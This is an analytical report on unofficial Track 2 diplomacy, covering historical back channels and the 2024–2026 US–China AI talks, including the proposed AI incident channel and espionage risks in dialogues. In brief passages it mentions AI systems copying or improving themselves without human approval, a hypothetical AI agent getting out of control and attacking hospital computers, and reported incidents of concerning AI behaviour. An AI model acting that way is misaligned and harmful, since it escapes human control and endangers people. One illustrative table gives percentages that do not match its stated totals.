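Supporters of Track 2 often cite the Oslo Accords, the first of which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed in 1993. For many years before that, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman had brought influential Israelis and Palestinians together for confidential workshops. Kelman believed the workshops trained people who might later negotiate, produced ideas for the negotiations and made it politically easier to start them.

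The Oslo negotiations were separate from the workshops. They began in early 1993 as secret meetings in Norway between two Israeli academics and Palestinian officials, and Israeli officials took over a few months later. This is a clear case of unofficial talks becoming official ones. Kelman's contribution was more indirect, so it is harder to measure. The accords failed to produce a final peace settlement, which makes them a better example of starting an agreement than of ending a conflict.

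Tobias Böhmelt's statistical study estimated that official mediation is about 1.2 times as effective when it has unofficial support. If official mediators working alone succeeded in 40 out of 100 disputes, they would succeed in 48 with that support. The study also found that official mediation generally works better than unofficial mediation.

But the same result could appear even if unofficial talks had no effect. Suppose official mediators succeed in 60% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones, whether or not anyone holds unofficial talks.

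| Type of mediation | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official only | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Official and unofficial | 70% | 30% | 48% |

The second group does 1.2 times as well only because it contains more easy disputes. Organisers might choose easy disputes because they look promising, or governments that are ready to settle might be more likely to let their citizens meet. If organisers instead chose the most difficult disputes, the true benefit would be greater than 1.2.

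The figure is also a poor guide to US–China dialogues. Böhmelt studied mediation, in which a third party helps opponents settle a conflict. Most of the US–China meetings are meant to prevent an accident or a war, and success in prevention is much harder to recognise.

### American and Chinese nuclear experts

An unofficial contact may have influenced American policy towards China before the two countries had diplomatic relations. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. His Pugwash contacts led him to Prague, where in 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech with links to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, told him that Moscow feared an understanding between the United States and China. Kissinger became national security adviser two years later and then helped arrange such an understanding.

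The historian Niall Ferguson gives Pugwash some of the credit. Founders Pledge is more cautious, because Kissinger knew well how European powers had played rivals off against each other, and any adviser might have seen the opportunity once Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border in 1969. The conversation gave an American useful information about a Soviet fear, but it did nothing to calm relations between the superpowers.

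Direct contact between nuclear weapons experts came much later. In the mid-1990s scientists from the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began an exchange programme with their Chinese counterparts. Both governments approved it, so it was more official than Track 2. The scientists discussed how to verify arms control agreements and how to stop anyone stealing nuclear material. In 1998, at an institute in Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking it.

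The programme collapsed soon afterwards. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied. Prosecutors also charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, but never with passing secrets to China. The exchanges had stopped by the time he pleaded guilty to a single count in 2000.

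The demonstration in Beijing was a practical result, and both countries would have benefited from better protection of nuclear material. But this shared interest and several years of personal contact did not protect the programme once American politicians saw Chinese weapons scientists mainly as spies. The exchanges needed some trust between the governments to continue, and they had not created enough to survive a scandal.

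The Pacific Forum's dialogues, which Founders Pledge has helped fund, are closer to Track 2. Their Chinese partner has been the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum attributes the Chinese delegates' reserve partly to China's smaller arsenal and its policy of keeping rivals uncertain. Delegates who follow that policy can't be very open without undermining it, however well they know the Americans.

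At the group's 2024 meeting, the Chinese delegates gave their assurance that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. According to Santoro, they said they were convinced that China could win a war there without nuclear weapons. This is more informative than a simple promise, because an analyst can compare it with what is known about Chinese conventional forces, but the delegates' apparent confidence that China could win is not very reassuring.

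The dialogue also did not stop China from suspending official nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024, in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Unofficial meetings can be more useful when official talks are suspended, because they may be the only ones left. But there is no public sign that the assurance changed American nuclear plans, and a careful planner would not have relied on it.

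### The warning in 2020

The strongest case for US–China back channels is the scare of 2020, when China feared an "October surprise", an attack shortly before the American presidential election. Ruhl's anonymous source said the Pentagon learned of this fear through unofficial dialogues.

General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October. He reportedly reminded Li that they had known each other for five years and promised, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

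Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that intelligence had led American officials to believe the Chinese were worried about an attack, and that he had made the call to reassure them. He did not mention unofficial dialogues. This doesn't contradict Ruhl's source, because the Pentagon could have received the same warning from both intelligence and the dialogues. But Milley's account makes it less likely that the dialogues were essential. They may have made the intelligence more believable, or alerted officials earlier, since Ruhl dates the Chinese fears to the summer.

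China did not attack, but it might not have done so even without the call. The episode does show that frightened officials may want to tell a rival about their fear, and that a dialogue gives them another way to do it.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Who carried the message | What leaders already wanted | Result | Evidence that unofficial contact mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
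| Test ban, 1963 | Scientists, including Kennedy's adviser | An end to the fallout problem and lower tension after Cuba | Treaty, without the black boxes | Moderate for the talks, weak for the treaty |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Soviet scientists with access to leaders | An arms control agreement | Treaty | Strong for the scientists' change of mind, moderate for the leaders' |
| First Oslo accord, 1993 | Academics, then officials | A way to negotiate secretly | Accord, but no final peace | Strong for the talks in Norway, weaker for Kelman's workshops |
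| Laboratory exchanges, 1990s | Government scientists | Better protection of nuclear material | Joint demonstration, then collapse | Strong, but for a small result |
| Taiwan assurance, 2024 | Pacific Forum delegates | Less risk of nuclear war | No known change in policy | None public |
| Fear of attack, 2020 | Participants in several dialogues | To prevent a war by mistake | Reassuring telephone call | One anonymous source |

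Where back channels had the most important results, the people carrying the message had access to leaders who already had a reason to act on it. The message was also fairly specific. Khrushchev could offer automatic stations, Brezhnev could limit missile defences, and Milley could make a telephone call. None of them had to believe that the other side was generally trustworthy.

Kubbig lists three similar conditions for Pugwash's success: a subject that is becoming important at the right moment, lasting networks, and a strategy based on common interests. But a list drawn from successes can't show how often dialogues fail under the same conditions. Under Johnson, Pugwash also had lasting networks and a common interest, yet the American group lost much of its influence in Washington. The leaders' willingness to listen seems to matter most, and participants in a dialogue have little control over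 it.

Three governments backed the Trilateral Process of the 1990s, giving it more powerful support than any of the unofficial dialogues had, but it stalled when it reached Russia's military laboratories. This suggests that back channels work best when both sides can act without exposing something they badly want to hide.

### How many failures are missing?

Nobody knows how many unofficial dialogues have failed, because organisers have little reason to publish accounts of meetings that achieved nothing. Funders and researchers therefore look for lessons in famous dialogues such as Pugwash, which won a Nobel Prize, far more often than in ones that ended after a few years because the participants had stopped learning anything.

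Participants have also written much of the history. Evangelista notes that until the mid-1990s the main historian of Pugwash was Rotblat, who had helped run it for decades. Professional historians have since worked in archives in many countries, but Evangelista found curiously little in many chapters of Kraft and Sachse's book about whether Pugwash affected decisions on war and peace. Even good documentation of a dialogue may therefore not show whether it changed what governments did.

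The published record probably makes back channels look more effective than they are, because people who took part in a success eventually want credit for it, as Wiesner did, and usually nobody wants to claim a failure. Some successes must be missing from the record too. Governments value unofficial talks partly because they can deny them, and an official who takes an idea from a dialogue may prefer to present it as his own.

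Archives can correct this, but slowly. Barrett explained why China left Pugwash in 1960 by reading Foreign Ministry files from the time, including officials' private judgements of the conferences. The Pugwash leaders who kept inviting Beijing didn't have those files, and the organisers of today's dialogues don't know what Chinese officials are writing about them.

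## Have the AI talks changed American or Chinese policy?

The AI talks have produced several promises and a plan for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents, but little public evidence shows that either government now builds, sells or uses AI differently because of them. Experts in unofficial dialogues discussed human control of nuclear weapons and incident reporting before the governments agreed on them. But officials had other reasons to adopt both ideas, and the public evidence does not show that either decision came from an unofficial meeting.

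### What the unofficial talks proposed

In December 2020 the magazine *Noema* published a joint article by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Drawing on early meetings of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, they proposed, among other things, that the two countries discuss which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. Official talks since then have not produced a list of forbidden targets.

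The dialogue's work on shared terms has not obviously influenced the governments' language either. When Trump and Xi set up an official dialogue in September 2026, their governments published different names for it. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump had pushed for the change because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". But Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The experts' definitions cover military terms, so they might not have prevented this difference. A better test will be whether officials use such work when they have to define an AI incident.

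The International Dialogues on AI Safety have made more detailed proposals. In Beijing in March 2024, the participating scientists called for red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they proposed agreements for national AI safety authorities to work together on reporting incidents and planning for emergencies.

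One founder of the series, Andrew Yao, has some standing with China's leaders. Xi wrote him a letter of praise in June 2024, and in July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The timing suggests that the dialogues may have influenced the Party, but the letter was about Yao's teaching and research, and Chinese scientists can also advise the Party without going through an international meeting.

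R. David Edelman's seven years of unofficial talks led him to stress concerns that both countries share. In a conversation in Geneva in 2026, he and Ryan Hass of Brookings discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, and the prospects for new official talks. American officials planned to raise cyberattacks when those talks began a few months later. The results that China listed in September did not include biology.

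### Geneva and the nuclear promise

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They issued no joint statement.

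Six months after the Geneva session, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva session for the agreement. The timing is consistent with this, but Washington had wanted this promise for some time.

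In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the United States had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. American officials therefore did not need to get the idea from an unofficial dialogue.

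China took longer to accept the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. At the Seoul summit on military AI in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document calling for it. China attended but did not endorse the document. Two months later, Xi accepted a similar principle in Lima.

If unofficial talks made a difference, they probably helped Beijing agree. Human control of nuclear weapons was a main subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Fu Ying's career gave her contacts in the Foreign Ministry. American delegates could have explained that the proposal was not a trick to learn how China commands its nuclear forces.

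But China may have rejected the Seoul document because of something else in it, or because it preferred to deal with Washington directly. The overlap in timing and subject fits either explanation. Testimony from a Chinese official, like Gorbachev's about Pugwash, would be much better evidence.

The promise probably changed little. It repeated existing American policy, and there is no public evidence that China had planned to let a machine decide when to launch. Neither government can inspect the other's software to check whether it is keeping the promise. The promise also allows AI to influence the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but would be relying on a false warning.

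### How official talks restarted

The two governments did not hold another official session on AI for more than two years. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams, which had met in Munich in February 2024, held five more rounds by June 2026. Chinese experts also called publicly for cooperation. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, said at Davos in January 2026 that official talks should resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

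Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue when they met in Beijing in mid-May. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors". He said it might begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda or date. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had encouraged both countries to "check brakes before setting off" and to compete on safety.

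The first session took about 18 weeks to arrange. It was held in New York on 20 September, as part of wider trade talks. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He wanted the two countries to move "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said that the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue.

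Li called the talks "not bad". The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the American proposal, but it accepted it within a week. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to China's list of results, the two militaries would also conclude an agreement on crisis communication as soon as possible.

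Trump did not want the talks to restrict AI. On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for safeguards at the summit.

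Bessent explained the American aims more fully in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This is close to the argument for unofficial talks, some of which the National Committee runs. But the leaders had agreed on the incident channel six weeks earlier, so the speech is weak evidence of where that idea came from.

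### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

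Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements and said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But in a longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

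The difference between "any" and "major" matters for weapons like the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a person's approval. A rule covering any military decision might forbid this, but a rule covering only major actions probably would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

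The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks the two countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and to make sure it always stays under human control. The article does not mention guardrails, military AI or the incident channel.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
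| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| AI safeguards in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | More communication about safety risks |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI in general always under human control |

Xi may have agreed to everything Trump and Bessent described, since Xinhua's account is short and could have left things out. But both governments' accounts included the promise about nuclear weapons, so either could quote it to the other. An American official who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would have no such Chinese text to cite.

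### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the official session planned for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit two days later does not mention such a session.

The White House may have been referring to the leaders' own meeting. The Korea Times suggested this in September, and Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the "session" was part of an hour in which the leaders also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, which would have left little time to compare methods of testing AI models.

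The new US–China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the meeting during the Shenzhen summit, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By early December, no similar announcement about a separate AI session had come to light, though officials may have met privately. The leaders could return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

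### Where did the incident channel come from?

Unofficial experts proposed something like the incident channel before the governments did. The scientists in Venice called for cooperation on incident reporting two years earlier. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS suggested ways for the two countries to communicate about AI-related incidents. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning.

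The wording is similar too. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises Xiao's proposal as "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Xinhua's short September notice, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), announces a "communication channel for AI-related incidents". But the first phrase is the newsletter's English summary, and there are few other ways to describe such a channel.

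It was also Bessent, not a Chinese official, who proposed the idea in New York. Xiao's proposal could have led to Bessent's only if someone had passed it from Chinese experts to the US Treasury. American participants in the Brookings dialogue could have done this, and Founders Pledge paid for briefings of Trump administration officials in 2025. But Founders Pledge has not published evidence that those briefings covered an incident channel or reached Bessent's staff.

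The Institute for Security and Technology is another possible source of the idea for an AI incident line. It was planning US–China talks with money from Founders Pledge and was already working on CATALINK, a communication system for international crises. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three of its staff, discusses the planned line, but it appeared after American officials had announced the line.

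It is easier to see how unofficial talks might have helped China accept. Beijing agreed within six days, which suggests its officials had already thought about the idea. They may have heard it from Xiao, Cai or colleagues who had discussed it with Americans. They may also have learned of the American plan through official contacts before the New York meeting.

Officials could easily have thought of an incident channel themselves. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, and American and Chinese leaders already had a telephone line for military crises. Suppose that governments in this position would create an AI channel 80% of the time without any unofficial influence, and 90% of the time with it. Someone who thought such influence was as likely as not should then raise the probability only from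 50% to about 53% on learning that the channel exists:

(0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 0.53

A distinctive detail that appeared first in a Track 2 paper and later in government policy would be stronger evidence of influence, because coincidence would be less likely. An unusual threshold for reporting incidents would be one example, but the governments have not yet published a threshold to compare.

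### Other reasons the governments may have acted

Rapid progress in AI itself gave both governments a reason to talk. On 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy institute in Beijing, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of that progress. Its experts warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. A Chinese official who read this could have recognized the subject's importance without hearing about it from a foreign delegate.

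Actual incidents may have added to the pressure. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the American side planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own. The Americans also wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. In its article on the September agreement, CBS News linked to a report about six more incidents of unexpected or concerning AI behavior involving OpenAI. Such incidents would account well for Bessent's choice of an alert system, although he did not attribute the proposal to any one of them.

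Trade negotiations explain the timing better. When the officials met in New York, a tariff truce was due to end on 10 November, as was China's suspension of export controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. The AI proposal let the leaders announce something without making concessions on tariffs or chips. China listed it as one of eight results, which also included the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta.

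The choice of negotiators also suggests a link to trade. The White House, State Department and Chinese Foreign Ministry ran the AI talks in 2024, but treasury and trade officials took charge in 2026. They have less obvious links to dialogues whose members come mostly from the military and foreign policy. If unofficial experts influenced the treasury and trade officials, they probably did so through other people.

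The leaders also had their own interests. Bessent said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump wanted to protect the American lead in AI, which helps explain why he accepted a way to communicate but resisted new restrictions. Xi could use the agreement to show that China was a responsible power and an equal of the United States.

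Company leaders could also reach the two presidents more directly than most Track 2 delegates could. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were expected at the state dinner for Xi in September. The same group had gone to Beijing in May. They may have discussed only business, but their presence makes it harder to credit unofficial experts with whatever the leaders decided about AI.

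These explanations can all be partly true. The trade calendar brought the negotiators together, and more powerful models made AI an obvious subject to discuss. Unofficial talks may have made a particular proposal easier to understand or accept. That would be a real contribution, but a much smaller one than getting the governments to talk.

### What the governments did while they were talking

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

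Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, Stan reported that the two sides had signed nothing on AI in May, and that chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there.

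The November restrictions are no evidence that dialogue has slowed the race, though they did not break a promise, because Greer had kept chips out of the AI talks. A government might also restrict chips to protect its lead even if it had become less suspicious of its rival's intentions. Given Chinese fears of containment, the restrictions may have increased suspicion in Beijing more than a meeting about safety could reduce it.

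China has not announced a major concession either. In May, Bessent aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but Chinese companies release many of theirs for anyone to download. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026) described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The published results of the talks contain no commitment by China to stop companies from releasing their most dangerous models. Washington could easily see such a change, and China would lose some influence abroad by making it.

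Trump's language changed between September and November, from leaving AI as it was to accepting minimum guardrails. This might be the start of a policy change. But so far, no published rule requires American or Chinese developers to do anything differently because of what the leaders said in Shenzhen.

### Who would send an alert, and when?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks, but EconoTimes noted in November that the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They also have not defined a "serious" incident.

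Suppose, for example, that an AI agent run by a Chinese company gets out of control and starts attacking computers in American hospitals. The company would probably know first and would have to tell Chinese officials, who would decide whether to warn Washington. An American official would then have to receive the warning, judge whether it was true, and pass it to whoever was deciding how to respond. If any of these people waited until morning, the Americans might already have concluded that China was attacking them.

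The sender would have reasons to wait. An early warning might be a false alarm. It would also reveal a failure that the company or government might prefer to hide, and it could expose what the company's models can do. If governments reported every minor fault, recipients might stop taking the alerts seriously.

The receiver might doubt the alert, because a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. Participants in the Green-Land exercise had the same difficulty. An alert would be more convincing if it came with technical evidence, or if the sender shut the system down while the other side watched the attack stop.

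Unofficial experts could help with much of this. A Track 2 group could draft a threshold, test it on hypothetical incidents and give it to officials in both countries. If the final rules closely followed that draft, the similarity would be the best evidence so far that unofficial AI talks had influenced policy.

The governments would still have to use the channel when they were angry with each other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused the American defense secretary's request for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart.

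## How can a dialogue mislead its participants or damage official diplomacy?

A government can use a dialogue to mislead participants about its plans or abilities. A dialogue can also damage official diplomacy if one side mistakes a delegate's opinion for a government's offer, or if the meetings replace action. Chinese intelligence officers have posed as independent scholars, and East German intelligence paid a group of retired Western generals. It is much harder to show that either deception changed what a Western government did.

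### A reformer from the Ministry of State Security

In the early 2000s, many American experts saw the China Reform Forum, a Chinese think tank, as a source of insight into how China's leaders thought. One of its vice presidents, Ding Huisong, told American diplomats that gradual democratic reform in China was inevitable and that the country would have to reckon with the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. The Australian researcher Alex Joske has identified Ding as a career officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency.

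Joske tells this story in his book *Spies and Lies* and in Lee's interview with him, *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West*. Ding's remarks became public when WikiLeaks released American embassy cables. Such remarks could ruin a Chinese official, but Ding kept his position, so Joske infers that they were part of his job. The fact that Ding kept his position suggests that his superiors didn't object, but it doesn't prove that they told him what to say.

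Joske also argues that the MSS promoted the idea of China's "peaceful rise", that it could become powerful without challenging the United States, to lull Washington. Zheng Bijian popularised the phrase through the China Reform Forum. The law professor Ku (2023), in *How China’s Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, accepts that the MSS penetrated almost every kind of high-level contact between the two countries, but doubts that this changed American policy. China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea at the time, and American officials were preoccupied with terrorism, Iraq and Afghanistan. They already wanted to believe that China was no threat, and had some evidence for that belief.

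Zheng's claim may have been partly true when he made it, because later leaders could have changed course. The case is good evidence that a respected dialogue partner can be working for an intelligence agency, but weak evidence that Washington would otherwise have acted differently.

Two of Joske's other cases show what a front can gain besides belief. In the 1980s the financier George Soros set up a fund to support civil society in China, and had to work with a local partner led by a senior MSS officer. Soros has spoken publicly about the fund's takeover, so this case doesn't rest on Joske's research alone. In 1993 a Chinese think tank invited Bob Hawke, a former Australian prime minister, to visit. During the trip it went into business with him, selling foreign companies access to Chinese officials. Joske says Hawke's partners were undercover officers and their associates, and that Hawke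 didn't seem to realise it. Retired officials also fill many seats at Track 2 meetings, and a host could offer them similar business.

As early as 1939, Zhou Enlai, later China's premier, called for "nestling intelligence in the united front", the Chinese Communist Party's network for influencing people outside the Party (quoted in Joske, *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, 2023). *Battling for Overseas Hearts and Minds* (2023), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, concludes that foreigners who help this work often do so unwittingly.

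Joske's testimony does not mention the current dialogues on AI or biosecurity. Some Chinese partners have well-known official ties. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) describes CACDA as affiliated with the Foreign Ministry and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies with the army. Americans who know this can take it into account, which they couldn't do with Ding.

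Ku advises applying an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese contacts say. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how large it should be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing would accept a limit on military AI, and a Chinese scholar says it would. An honest, well-informed scholar might say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An undercover officer with orders to reassure Americans might say it 80% of the time in either case. If the speaker is equally likely to be a scholar or an officer, a false claim would come up 50% of the time, and the analyst's new estimate is:

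(0.40 × 0.80) ÷ (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 0.52

The estimate would have risen to 0.73 if the speaker were certainly honest, and stayed at 0.40 if he were certainly an officer. The remark therefore provides some evidence even when there is a serious risk of deception.

### "Stacked with collectors"

One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Founders Pledge names neither the source nor the dialogues. Collecting information is different from spreading lies, and can even help a message reach Beijing.

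The delegates may be at more risk than the information they discuss. Joske thinks Chinese agencies probably see international networks as a good place to recruit well-connected people. Conversation at the bar can show which American is short of money or angry with a former employer, even if nobody reveals a secret.

### East German money and Western peace groups

In December 1979 NATO decided to place new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and huge protests followed. *Stasi Operations in the Netherlands, 1979–89*, by the historian de Graaf, uses the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, to study its efforts to influence the Dutch peace movement. The Stasi gave 100,000 West German marks a year to Generals for Peace, a respected group of retired Western officers. East Germany also spent about 110,000 marks on a Dutch communist campaign against the neutron bomb.

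The German magazine Das Blättchen (2026) still praises the generals for putting peace before the interests of their profession. The generals may well have believed everything they said. The Stasi did not need them to lie, because their views suited East Germany and the payments helped those views reach a wider audience.

A Dutch church peace council was harder for East Germany to manage. East Germany welcomed the council's campaign against nuclear weapons until the council began to criticise Warsaw Pact missiles too and made contact with dissidents. The Stasi then tried to isolate the council's secretary, Mient Jan Faber. It invited his critics to East Berlin and led Dutch church groups to believe that East German churches no longer wanted to deal with him. East German churches froze most of their exchanges with the council, and a planned joint platform with East German dissidents never formed.

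This is clear evidence that an intelligence service can damage unofficial contacts between two countries. But de Graaf judges the operations a strategic failure. In 1987 Stasi analysts correctly identified where Dutch and American policy differed, but the East German leader, Erich Honecker, did not use their findings when he visited the Netherlands.

Historians disagree about how much influence the communist governments had on the wider movement. Gerhard Wettig, drawing on Soviet archives, argues that Moscow directed the West German protests. Nehring and Ziemann (2011), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, reply that the movement grew out of church groups and protests against nuclear power, and was already growing before NATO's decision. Only a minority of the almost 700 groups that supported a 1981 demonstration in Bonn had ties to the West German Communist Party. Many activists also knowingly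 chose to work with communists.

The two accounts are partly compatible. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, critics in the 1980s had only circumstantial evidence that communists were trying to influence the movement, though the critics later turned out to be right. The files prove that the attempts and payments were real, but a government can fund part of a movement without controlling the rest.

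Mass protests are also very different from a closed meeting of 40 experts. Generals for Peace is the closest parallel, because its members had the kind of authority that organisers look for in a delegate. Suspicion alone can do harm too. Founders Pledge quotes a Reagan administration official who called Pugwash officials "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Joseph Rotblat admitted that a few Soviet scientists came to push the party line, but said most were genuine.

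### Boasts and reassurances

A government can use a dialogue to make itself look stronger than it is. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited by Founders Pledge, warns that exaggerated claims about AI could lead other countries to spend heavily trying to match abilities that may be unachievable. For example, a Chinese delegate might hint that an army laboratory has an AI system that can find submarines. If the Pentagon tested the idea and could not make it work, it might take its own failure as a sign that China was ahead and spend more.

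A dialogue can also give false reassurance, and the listener may contribute to it. According to The Japan Times (2024), American delegates asked what China might do if it faced defeat over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates then gave an assurance that China would not make nuclear threats over the island. They were confident that China would win, but that didn't answer the question. An American who reported only the assurance would make it sound firmer than it was, even if every Chinese delegate had been sincere.

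### When one side says more

Chinese delegates often read out prepared positions and share less than the Americans do. Some of this is policy, but it isn't necessarily deceit. In a 2011 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese arms control expert Li Bin explained that China's nuclear scientists were used to international exchanges, while officers in its missile force had much less experience with them. An officer who has never attended such a meeting may read from a script because he is afraid of making a mistake.

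Even a few disclosures can be valuable to Washington, as Santoro has argued. Suppose an American delegate makes 20 factual statements, 18 of which are already in public documents, and a Chinese delegate makes five, four of which are new. Washington learns four new things and Beijing learns two, even though the American made four times as many statements.

This reply is convincing as long as the Americans mostly repeat public information. Guest and Williams point out that a delegate might reveal what his country's AI systems can do in order to build trust. If the other side reveals nothing in return, he has given away useful information and gained only a politer atmosphere. A government that releases only four facts can also choose them carefully.

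### How unofficial talks can get in the way of official ones

Founders Pledge warns that a badly run dialogue can "short-circuit" official diplomacy. Suppose American negotiators refuse to discuss chip controls, but a former senior official says over dinner that Washington might relax them in return for access to Chinese laboratories. He is only thinking aloud, but his Chinese counterpart knows that governments sometimes use delegates to test an idea, and reports the remark as a possible offer. Beijing may then reject what the negotiators propose and wait for something better.

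Participants are more likely to misjudge whether someone is speaking for a government because the two delegations have different relationships with their own governments. Chinese participants need permission to attend, and may assume that a retired American general is also speaking with approval. The Americans can make the opposite mistake and treat an official Chinese position as one scholar's opinion.

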